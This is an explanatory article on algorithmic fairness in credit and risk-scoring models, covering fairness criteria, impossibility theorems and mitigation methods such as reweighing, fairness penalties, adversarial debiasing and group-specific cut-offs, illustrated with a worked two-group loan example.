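# How Overriding Patterns in Training Data Changes a Model's Outputs, Accuracy and Fairness

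## What does it mean to override what the data say?

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Chatbots work the same way, but are fitted to text instead of case files. The formula picks up whatever patterns help predict the records, often including differences between groups of people. One group may have repaid its loans more often than another, for example, or had fewer arrests.

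An override is a deliberate change that stops a model from following a pattern it would otherwise learn from its data. Sometimes a developer, a court or a legislature decides that such a change is needed. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the underlying dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed rival definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. In the United States, some overrides could count as deceiving consumers under a Federal Trade Commission proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

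### How a model learns from records

Training starts from a table in which each row describes one past case. Most of the columns are inputs, such as income or years at the present address, and one column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict ("repaid" or "defaulted", written as 1 or 0). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are more or less arbitrary at the start. The computer runs the rows through the formula, compares each prediction with its label and calculates the average error, which is called the training objective. It then shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction reduces that error, and repeats the process many times.

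A common measure of error is the squared gap between prediction and label. Suppose 100 past applicants look identical in every input column, and 40 of them repaid (label 1) while 60 did not (label 0). If the model gives all of them the prediction *q*, the average squared error is 0.4(1 − *q*)² + 0.6*q*². This is smallest at *q* = 0.4, where it equals 0.24, so training pulls the prediction towards the share of these applicants who repaid. A developer who wants the model to predict 0.6 for them must either accept an average error of 0.28 on the same records or change the set-up so that 0.6 becomes the better answer.

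The reason only 40 repaid doesn't affect that sum, which would be the same if the other 60 had lost their jobs, if the lender had charged them ruinous rates, or if a clerk had entered half of them wrongly.

The usual test of a finished model has the same flaw. Developers hold some rows back from training and measure accuracy as the percentage of those rows on which the model's classification matches the label. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call this "label alignment", a more exact name. They describe US lenders who refused loans to qualified Black applicants and recorded them as likely to default. A model trained on those files repeats the mistake, and the test counts its answers as correct because the held-back files contain the same mistake.

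Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word in a text, so the text itself supplies the labels and there is no separate column of outcomes. Accuracy in the strict technical sense then means matching the probabilities of the language in the training text, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in a joint comment opposing the FTC's proposal. These advocacy groups consider accuracy a clear idea for a medical classifier with known diagnoses, less clear for a tool that rates job applications, and incoherent for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They do accept that a single factual statement in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong, which matters because much of what people ask chatbots is factual.

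### What an override may be aimed at

The effect of overriding a gap between groups depends on how the gap got into the data.

The records may be wrong. Tools that predict reoffending are trained on arrests because there is no complete record of the crimes people commit. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a case in which the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Recorded reoffending then differs between the groups even if true reoffending does not, and a model that fits the records well will overstate the risk of the group that the police arrest more readily. Label bias is this kind of error in the records, which differs between groups. An override that targets it is an attempt to bring the model's predictions closer to the truth.

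In other cases the records are accurate but reflect an unequal history. *Credit Access in the United States*, a study that joins credit-bureau files to Census Bureau data, found that by age 30, 73% of Black individuals had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 36% of White individuals. The figure was 62% for people from low-income families and 20% for people from high-income ones. The researchers had records for more than 25 million Americans, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, in which one of them, the economist Nathaniel Hendren, says they think the differences have their roots in childhood. A lender who ignores these differences will misjudge how many of its loans go bad, but one who acts on them lets the effects of an unequal childhood carry over into its lending decisions.

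Calling such a gap the product of injustice goes a step further. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, use the deliberately neutral term "life's bias" for the conditions that lead people of equal potential to differ, such as the quality of their schools or their parents' income and connections. They add "unjust" only where the condition is itself a wrong, as when people routinely act on stereotypes about men and women. Someone who wants to override the credit gap because of past injustice is therefore making both a causal claim and a moral one, and the late payments on file don't establish either.

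Finally, society may reject the use of a pattern even when it is true and nobody's fault. Many US states limit how far a car insurer may count a death in the family against a customer. Bereavement can cause financial hardship, which makes people more likely to claim after even a minor accident, so the connection in the insurer's data may well be real. Legislators restrict its use anyway because they believe people should not pay more for something they could not help. Rules about protected characteristics, the traits such as race or sex that the law or a designer restricts as a basis for decisions, can likewise apply without proof that the pattern is false.

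A developer cannot tell from the training table which of these situations applies. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why by separating three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities one would like to base decisions on, such as an applicant's real ability. The observed space holds what one can measure, such as a test score, and the decision space holds the outcomes. Only the last two are visible, so any claim about the construct space requires an assumption. The paper describes two that much of the field makes without saying so. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are faithful, so a gap in the data is a gap in reality. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the relevant quality, so a gap in the data must come from the measuring.

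Hertweck and colleagues object that "we're all equal" is ambiguous. It could mean that the groups have the same abilities today, in which case an observed gap is a measurement error. It could also mean that they were born with the same potential, in which case the gap may be real by the time people apply for a loan or a job. They also argue, with two counterexamples, that tracing a gap to measurement error or unjust conditions is not enough by itself to determine whether decision-makers should equalise outcomes. Outside evidence, such as surveys of drug use when the labels are drug arrests, can make one reading more likely than another, but someone has to collect it.

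### Two groups of loan applicants

In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a lender for a loan. The lender's model gives each applicant either a high score or a low one. In both groups, 90% of applicants with high scores would repay, and 40% of those with low scores would. The groups differ only in how many applicants get each score. The lender approves applicants with high scores and refuses those with low scores.

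| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 80 | 40 |
| – repay | 72 | 36 |
| – default | 8 | 4 |
| Low score, refused | 20 | 60 |
| – would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| – would have defaulted | 12 | 36 |

The lender is right when an approved applicant repays and when a refused one would have defaulted. That happens 84 times in A and 72 times in B, or in 156 of 200 cases (78%). No other rule that uses only these scores does better, because approving someone with a low score is a mistake six times in ten. Approving everybody would be right 140 times. (A real lender never learns what the refused applicants would have done, a difficulty that the example assumes away.)

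The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Here 80 of the 100 people in A and 60 of the 100 in B repay or would have repaid, so the base rates are 80% and 60%.

Demographic parity requires that groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates. The lender approves 80% of A and 40% of B, which is far short of parity. Hiring practice in the United States uses a looser rule of thumb, that the lower rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher one. The lender's ratio is one half, so it falls short of that threshold too.

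*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalised odds as the requirement that, among people with the same true outcome, the decision must not depend on group membership. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan, which is 72 of 80 in A (90%) but 36 of 60 in B (60%). The false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one, which is 8 of 20 in A (40%) and 4 of 40 in B (10%). Applicants who would repay are therefore four times as likely to be refused in B as in A, and applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan in A as in B. The paper also proposes a weaker requirement, "equal opportunity", under which only the true positive rates must match, and the lender fails that too.

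Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. In both groups, 90% of people with a high score and 40% of people with a low score have the outcome, so these scores are calibrated.

The lender has treated B unfairly by demographic parity and equalised odds, but not by calibration. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity. A lender with perfect foresight would violate it by approving exactly the 80 repayers in A and the 60 in B, while a lender who chose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other would satisfy it as long as the approval percentages matched. Equalised odds has neither defect, but both it and calibration assume that the labels are correct. Suppose that the lender's staff had recorded late payments as defaults for B and as repayments for A, and that 20 of B's 40 recorded defaulters had in fact paid in full.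 The true base rates would then be 80% in both groups, and B's true positive rate would be at most 50% instead of 60%, because the lender approved only 40 people in B and 80 repaid. Demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that can be checked without the label, so people who distrust the records have a reason to use it despite its faults.

### Why the criteria collide

Even a better model usually cannot keep its scores calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, is an example. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been classified as high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants classified as high-risk reoffended equally often in both groups.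 Both were correct, and researchers soon showed that this conflict is almost unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on a score. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must have the same average score in every group, and so must people who do not have it. The last two conditions generalise equal error rates from decisions to scores. The paper proves that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. This applies to any way of producing the scores, including a panel of human judges. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

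The proof fits the loan example well. Under calibration, the scores in a group must add up to the number of people who repay. In A the total is 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 = 80, and in B it is 40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4 = 60. Now suppose that the average score of a repayer is *y* in both groups and the average score of a defaulter is *x* in both groups. Adding up the scores of repayers and defaulters gives one equation for each group:

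80*y* + 20*x* = 80 (group A)

60*y* + 40*x* = 60 (group B)

The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so the lender would need perfect foresight, giving every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. The lender's actual scores average 0.85 for repayers in A and 0.70 for repayers in B, and 0.60 for defaulters in A and 0.45 for defaulters in B. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been identical, and many values of *x* and *y* would have satisfied them.

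For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the same conclusion with a single formula. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive classifications that turn out correct, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For A this gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4, and for B it gives 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1, as in the table. The middle factor is the same for both groups because 90% of approved applicants in each group repay. The first factor comes from the base rates, which no model can change. If the lender equalized the true positive rates while keeping the repayment rate among approved applicants at 90% in both groups, A's false positive rate would still be 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times B's.

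In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, a tool with equal predictive value and equal true positive rates for both groups would still have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. These rates include only recorded reoffending, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same crime, part of the gap in reoffending rates is label bias.

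Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ. Suppose a lender approves the same share *t* of repayers and the same share *f* of defaulters in both groups. It then approves 0.8*t* + 0.2*f* of A and 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of B, a difference of 0.2(*t* − *f*). This is zero only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, which it could do by drawing lots. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also finds that satisfying both criteria with unequal base rates leads to random selection. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, here 0.8 and 0.6, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores.

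These results show only that a single score, or a single yes-or-no classification, cannot have both properties. A lender can keep calibrated scores and still equalise the error rates of its decisions by treating the same score differently in groups A and B. Approved applicants in B are then less likely to repay than approved applicants in A, so the conflict has moved from the score to the decision. Smola and Smola show that partial fairness is compatible with useful prediction, though the trade-off gets worse as the difference between the groups' base rates grows. But their main theorem is that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list of fairness criteria and still fail some other test that is not on the list.

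So someone has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on how a mistake affects the person being judged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, because missed cases matter most there. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies a single cut-off to every patient needs a calibrated score, because otherwise the same score can represent different risks for different patients. Lending is harder to place, and the evidence on real credit scores does not make the choice easier. *Credit Access in the United States* reports tests for bias that point in opposite directions. At a given score, Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than others, so the scores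 understate the gap in repayment. Yet among people who go on to repay equally well, Black borrowers have lower scores. The loan example shows the second pattern but not the first, because its scores are calibrated.

### Where a developer can intervene

An override can happen at several points between the raw records and the final output. The first four points below apply to any model that scores people, and the last two apply mainly to chatbots.

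- The label. A developer can correct the recorded outcomes or train the model to predict a different outcome. The lender whose staff misbooked B's late payments would re-enter them as repayments.
- The inputs. A developer can delete a column, or transform the columns so that they carry less information about group membership. Deleting the protected characteristic alone achieves little, as Hardt and colleagues note, because other inputs often reveal it. An input of that kind, such as a postcode, is a proxy.
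- The training objective. To the average error the developer adds a fairness penalty, a term that grows with the difference between groups, or imposes a fairness constraint, a limit on that difference which the model must respect. Among the earlier work that Kleinberg and colleagues survey are learning algorithms that penalise departures from demographic parity.
- The thresholds. The model stays as it is, and the developer changes the score at which a refusal becomes an approval, perhaps separately for each group. Hardt and colleagues favour this route because it needs no retraining, only the scores, the groups and a set of known outcomes. With just two score bands, the lender would have to approve some of B's low scorers by lot, or refuse some of A's high scorers.
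- Post-training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human or machine feedback, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People compare possible answers, and the model shifts towards the ones they prefer. A preference against stereotyped answers enters here, alongside preferences about tone, length and when to stop talking.
- Instructions at use. A company can place standing instructions in front of every conversation, and users can add their own. The weights do not change, and whoever wrote the instruction can withdraw it at any time.

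For a credit model, the version without the override is the one that minimises plain average error on the records as they stand. It is much less clear what that version would be for a chatbot, since post-training is what makes the model usable. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation deny that any "unaltered" baseline exists.

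## How is a model trained to depart from a pattern?

Developers can make a model depart from a pattern in several ways. The loan example from the previous section is small enough to work through most of them by hand. In that example, 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, as would 60 of 100 in group B.

### Making some records count more

Reweighing leaves every record as it is but multiplies its error by a row weight. Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), calculate it for each combination of group and label:

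row weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Half of the applicants belong to A and 70% of all applicants repay, so repaid loans in A would make up 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the records if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 40%, so their weight is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875.

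| | Records | Row weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |
| A, defaulted | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, repaid | 60 | 1.167 | 70 |
| B, defaulted | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 70%. The loan example shows that training on the weighted data doesn't guarantee a model without discrimination, although Holistic AI, a company whose software library includes the method, says that it "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination".

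Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant has a high or a low score. Across both groups, the weighted repayment rate is 87.5% for high scores and 43.75% for low ones, compared with 90% and 40% before weighting. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50%, so no decisions change. If the model also has the group as an input, its predictions for high and low scorers become 84% and 28% in A, and 93% and 51% in B. The lender then approves 80% of A and everyone in B, which turns a 40-point gap in A's favour into a 20-point gap in B's favour.

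Results on real data are mixed too. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, tried reweighing on ten random splits of several standard datasets. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, reweighing reduced the difference between men's and women's true positive rates from 18.5 percentage points to 11.5. On the COMPAS data, the difference between Black and white defendants fell only from 18.8 points to 17.9. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, also found that reweighing often left a substantial disparity.

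Kamiran and Calders describe a blunter alternative, "massaging", which changes the labels. The developer trains a model on the original data, finds the records closest to its cut-off and flips their labels until the groups match. Turning ten of A's repayments into defaults and ten of B's defaults into repayments would bring both groups to 70%. Unlike correcting a clerk's mistakes, massaging changes labels whether or not they are wrong. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, it was often possible to beat massaging on either accuracy or disparity without doing worse on the other.

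Asiaee and Aryan apply reweighing inside boosting, a technique that builds a model out of many simple rules. After each round, boosting gives more weight to the records that the rules so far get wrong, and trains the next rule on those weights. The new method, FairProj, adds a step. It finds the closest set of weights that gives the positive cases in each group nearly the same total, and trains the next rule on that set. How large a vote the rule gets still depends on its error under the original weights, so most of the standard proof about boosting carries over. The share of training records that the model gets wrong is at most

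exp(−2 × Σ(γ − δ)²),

summed over the rounds. The edge γ is the amount by which a rule's accuracy on the balanced weights exceeds 50%, and δ is a "fairness cost" that grows with the distance between the balanced and the original weights.

The bound holds only if γ is larger than δ in every round. In the run on Adult that Asiaee and Aryan report in detail, γ averaged 0.133 and δ averaged 0.326, so the bound did not apply. The method still narrowed the gap in true positive rates to 4.3 points, but boosting stopped after 10 rounds instead of 100 and accuracy fell by about four points.

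### Adding a penalty to the error

With a simple fairness penalty for demographic parity, training minimises

average error + λ × |average prediction for A − average prediction for B|.

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the gap between the groups counts for more.

In the loan example, the average predictions start at 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Suppose the model is trained with squared error and can use both the score and the group. Every prediction in A then falls by λ and every prediction in B rises by λ, because spreading a change evenly over a group adds the least squared error. The averages meet at λ = 0.1, where the model predicts 0.8 for high scorers and 0.3 for low scorers in A, and 1.0 and 0.5 in B. Raising λ further has no effect.

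A model without the group column must give the same prediction to everyone with the same score. The score is a proxy for group, since 80% of group A but only 40% of group B have a high one. Training can therefore close the gap between the groups only by bringing the predictions for high and low scores together. At λ = 0.6, every applicant gets a prediction of 0.7, whatever their score.

Logistic regression, a common choice for credit models, multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Let *c* be the coefficient of a column that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the coefficients of the other inputs. The average total then differs between the groups by

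*c* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *d*₁ is the difference between the groups' averages on input 1, and so on. A penalty on this sum pushes each coefficient in proportion to its *d*. The group column has a *d* of 1. An input with the same average in both groups gets no direct push, while a strong proxy gets a large one. If the model has the group column, *c* can do most of the work: as λ rises it moves past zero and takes the opposite sign, until it cancels the difference that the proxies bring in. Without that column, the proxies' own coefficients have to shrink or offset one another.

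The choice of penalty matters because reducing one gap between groups can widen another. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalties on the same kind of neural network. On the Adult dataset, a penalty on the difference in average predictions cut the demographic parity gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 1.3. It also more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, the difference in true positive rates, which had been 8.4 points.

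Liu and colleagues propose a penalty that compares the whole distribution of predictions in one group, *p*, with the distribution in the other, *q*:

−log[(∫*pq*)² / (∫*p*² ∫*q*²)].

This is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whereas two very different distributions can have the same average. On Adult, the new penalty brought both gaps down to between 2 and 3 points. When the researchers reduced λ to recover accuracy, the gap under many of the older penalties rose sharply at around 82% accuracy. With the new penalty, that happened at about 85%, close to the 85.6% that the network reached with no penalty. A heavier penalty didn't always help, though. Among the weights plotted for Adult, which went up to 0.1, the gap was smallest at 0.05.

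### Training a second model to detect the group

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict a person's group from the main model's output. If the adversary does better than guessing, the output still contains information about the group.

The two models train together. The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce its own error, *L*_A. The main model, whose prediction error is *L*_P, adjusts its weights against the direction

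∇*L*_P − proj(∇*L*_P) − α∇*L*_A.

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which an error rises fastest, so following −∇*L*_P is ordinary training. The projection is the part of ∇*L*_P that lies along ∇*L*_A, and subtracting it prevents the main model from improving in ways that also help the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the main model is penalised only for information about the group that cannot be inferred from that label.

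A small simulation shows how this changes the coefficients. The inputs are the group *r*, which is 0 or 1, and a proxy measurement *u* that is one unit higher on average in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression gives a total of roughly 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the total is roughly 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6. The coefficient of *u* barely changed, but the coefficient of *r* went from +0.7 to −0.6, and the difference between the groups' average totals fell from 1.4 to zero. In effect, each person's total now depends on how far their measurement is above or below their own group's average.

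Zhang and colleagues trained a model for equalised odds on the Adult dataset. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The true positive rate stayed at about 55% for women and fell from 63% to 57% for men. The gap in true positive rates narrowed mostly because the model identified fewer of the men who earned more than $50,000 (1,840 of 3,256, down from 2,062). It identified 327 of the 590 women who earned that much, up from 325.

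### Training as a game

With a penalty, the developer chooses λ and has to wait and see what gap results. Agarwal and colleagues turn this around. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, and the procedure looks for the multipliers that achieve it. They treat training as a game over the quantity

error + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ − limitₖ),

with one multiplier λₖ for each constraint. A learner chooses classifiers to make the quantity small, while an opponent chooses multipliers to make it large. The game runs in rounds:

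1. The current multipliers set a cost for each possible prediction on each training record.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. The procedure measures how far this classifier exceeds each limit, and raises the multipliers of the constraints that it breaks.
4. The rounds continue until neither side could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

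The result is a collection of classifiers, one from each round, and the finished model picks one of them at random for each decision.

For demographic parity, a wrong prediction costs 1 as usual, and each positive prediction for a member of group *a* costs an extra

λₐ/*p*ₐ − Σλ,

where *p*ₐ is the group's share of the records and the sum runs over all groups. With two groups of equal size, this amounts to a surcharge *s* on every approval in A and a discount of the same size in B. The cheapest rule is then to approve applicants in A whose chance of repaying is above (1 + *s*)/2, and applicants in B whose chance is above (1 − *s*)/2. In the loan example nothing happens until *s* reaches 0.2. At that point B's cut-off drops to 0.4, which is exactly the low scorers' chance of repaying. Just below 0.2 the lender approves 40% of B, and just above it 100%. Parity with A requires 80%, and the only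 way to get there is to mix the two rules, using the one that approves all of B two times out of three.

The costs apply to training records, so the finished classifiers can work without the group column. The method covers demographic parity, equalised odds and several related criteria. It does not cover calibration, because calibration concerns people who received the same prediction, and that set of people changes with every new classifier.

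Developers who don't want random decisions can skip the game, try a range of penalties and keep the classifier they like best. With two groups and demographic parity, they have only one number to vary. With four groups they have three, or six for equalised odds, and Agarwal and colleagues think searching over that many takes too much computation.

### Setting a separate cut-off for each group

A lender can also leave the model alone and change only the decisions. Hardt and colleagues describe how to find the best rule of this kind. For each group they work out every pair of true and false positive rates that the lender could reach by moving the cut-off or deciding some cases by lot. They then choose the cheapest pairs that satisfy the fairness criterion. The loan example has only two possible scores, so the lender has to use a lot in every case:

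| Requirement | Approvals in A | Approvals in B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All 80 high scorers | All 40 high scorers, 40 of 60 low scorers |
| Equal opportunity | All 80 high scorers | All 40 high scorers, 45 of 60 low scorers |
| Equalised odds | About 62 of 80 high scorers | All 40 high scorers, about 14 of 60 low scorers |

The rule for equalised odds gives both groups a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%. Approving everybody also satisfies equalised odds and is slightly more accurate, with 140 right decisions out of 200 compared with about 138. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would still prefer the rule in the table, and Hardt and colleagues' method lets the user set these costs.

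With a finer score there is less need for lots. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the most accurate cut-offs under demographic parity. Written as probabilities, they are

½ + *t*/(2*p*_A) for A and ½ − *t*/(2*p*_B) for B,

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the groups' shares of the population. The single number *t* determines both cut-offs, and a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. In the loan example *t* = 0.1 gives cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4, the same ones that the game arrives at.

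Someone with a 50% chance of repaying would get a loan in group B but not in group A. The lender therefore has to know each applicant's group when deciding, and cannot apply the rule if it doesn't collect this information or isn't allowed to use it. Reweighing, penalties, adversarial training and the game require this information only during training.

Group cut-offs are easy to adjust. If a regulator tightens the permitted gap, the lender only has to recalculate *t*, while with a penalty or a constraint it would normally have to train a new model. But adjusting a finished model can reduce accuracy more than training with the constraint from the start. Sakata and Fukuchi try to combine easy adjustment with higher accuracy. During training, their method moves predictions towards the cut-offs that would give full parity. Relaxing the limit later changes decisions only for people whose predictions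 fall between those cut-offs and the new ones, so a small relaxation recovers more accuracy when more predictions are close to the full-parity cut-offs.

The tests used four datasets and a score that combines accuracy and parity over a range of settings. On two datasets, the method scored higher than two other methods that need retraining for every setting. On the other two, it scored lower than at least one of them. It also scored higher than plain group cut-offs on all four datasets, but on Adult the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, and results varied by about 0.04 between runs. The method so far handles only two groups at a time and does not cover equalised odds.

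*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses group cut-offs to meet several fairness criteria at once. The method first searches for target true and false positive rates that keep every gap within its limit. It then mixes cut-offs at random to reach those rates while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On COMPAS and a set of US income records, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and equal predictive value together. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the method allows a small gap on each criterion.

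### Does the constraint hold on new data?

A model that meets a constraint on its training records may violate it on new applicants. The methods differ considerably in what they guarantee.

| Method | Needs the group at the moment of decision | Guarantee on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | No | None |
| Fairness penalty | No | None |
| Adversarial training | No | None under realistic conditions |
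| Game with multipliers | No | Yes, within a margin that depends on group size |
| Group cut-offs | Yes | Approximate, if the sample used to set them is large |
| Fairness layer | Yes | Yes, but for average outputs only |

Penalties do not reliably keep a model within a fairness limit. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, tested them on 32 synthetic datasets, choosing λ on separate validation data. In the runs with large batches, the models broke the limit 11 times, and in seven of those cases the gap was at least seven times the allowed size. A very large λ can prevent this, but it makes the model useless. On data about small-business loans, the heavily penalised model made the same prediction for every firm. On photographs, it recognised smiles with 50% accuracy, no better than chance, while other constrained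 models based on the same networks reached about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training achieves the desired kind of equality, but only if both models converge and their errors have a mathematical shape that, as they acknowledge, most neural networks lack. They call the method "touchy". Their first attempts at equalised odds often came closer to demographic parity, and they got the results on Adult only after increasing α during training.

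Agarwal and colleagues prove a stronger result for the game. With high probability, the gap on new data exceeds the chosen limit by at most a margin that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training records from each group. Four times as many records from a small minority would roughly halve its margin. The proof assumes that the new cases come from the same population and that the learning algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round.

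Even then, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the model is useful. When Asiaee and Aryan ran the game on Adult with a tight limit, the gap was exactly zero and accuracy was 76.1% in all ten splits. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so the model almost certainly predicted a low income for everyone, which would produce the same figures. Agarwal and colleagues, however, used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, and found that nearly all the methods they tried could remove much of the disparity with little effect on accuracy.

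In the same tests, which used datasets with thousands of records, group cut-offs left no statistically detectable gap on held-back records. Jiang and Dobriban warn that cut-offs estimated from small samples can be very noisy, and that there may be no cut-offs that satisfy the limits.

Troxell and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by building the constraint into the network as a final "fairness layer". The layer takes a batch of raw predictions *z* and replaces them with the closest predictions *p* that respect the limit:

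minimise ‖*p* − *z*‖² subject to |average *p* in A − average *p* in B| ≤ ε.

The layer applies the correction both in training and in use, so the limit is guaranteed to hold for new applicants, even those unlike the old ones. The rest of the network also learns with the layer in place, and on the small-business loans this gave slightly better risk rankings than applying the same correction to a finished model.

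The correction needs a batch of applicants, because a gap between groups can't be measured from a single applicant. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues let individual batches exceed the limit but keep a running multiplier that rises whenever one does, and they prove that the average gap per batch falls to the limit in the long run. A limit on error rates is harder for the layer to enforce, because error rates depend on which new applicants will repay, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

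The guarantee is also limited to average predictions and does not extend to yes-or-no decisions. In the loan example with ε = 0, the layer lowers every prediction in A by 0.1 and raises every prediction in B by 0.1, as the penalty did, so both groups average 0.7. B's low scorers move to exactly 0.5, so a lender that approves only applicants above 0.5 would still approve 80% of A and 40% of B.

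## How much accuracy does a fairness constraint cost?

In the last example, the fairness layer changed every prediction but no decision, so it would not have made the lender's decisions any less accurate. A constraint that changes decisions usually makes some of them worse. Published estimates of the loss in accuracy range from less than one percentage point to the model's entire gain over treating all applicants alike.

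### Why a single cut-off is the most accurate

Suppose an applicant's score *p* is their true chance of repaying. Approving the loan is then right with probability *p*, and refusing it is right with probability 1 − *p*, so approving is more likely to be right whenever *p* is above ½. The applicant's group makes no difference, because *p* already accounts for everything the lender knows about the applicant.

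If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the cut-off moves by the same amount for everyone. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the probability of repayment, *p*, is 0.8, so it should approve everyone above 0.8 in both groups.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, apply the same reasoning to courts that decide whether to detain defendants until trial. They rate a decision rule by the average, over all defendants, of

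*d* × (*p* − *c*).

Here *d* is 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the chance that the defendant would commit a violent crime while free, and *c* is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. Detaining someone raises the average if *p* is above *c* and lowers it if *p* is below, so the best rule has a single cut-off at *c*.

Now suppose the court must detain the same share of each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule is then to detain everyone above a risk cut-off set separately for each group, and that the same holds if false positive rates must match. The cut-off that picks out the riskiest 30% of one group will rarely pick out the riskiest 30% of another. When the groups' cut-offs differ, the court detains some people who are less dangerous than others it releases.

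The lender in the loan example made 120 loans, 80 in group A and 40 in group B. If it has to make 60 in each group, it must refuse 20 of A's high scorers and lend to 20 of B's low scorers.

| | Single cut-off | 60 loans in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in A and B | 80 and 40 | 60 and 60 |
| Repaid loans | 108 | 98 |
| Defaults | 12 | 22 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 156 | 136 |

Each swap replaces a borrower who has a 90% chance of repaying with one who has a 40% chance, so 20 swaps lose 10 repaid loans. Accuracy falls from 78% to 68%, which is worse than the 70% the lender would get by approving everybody.

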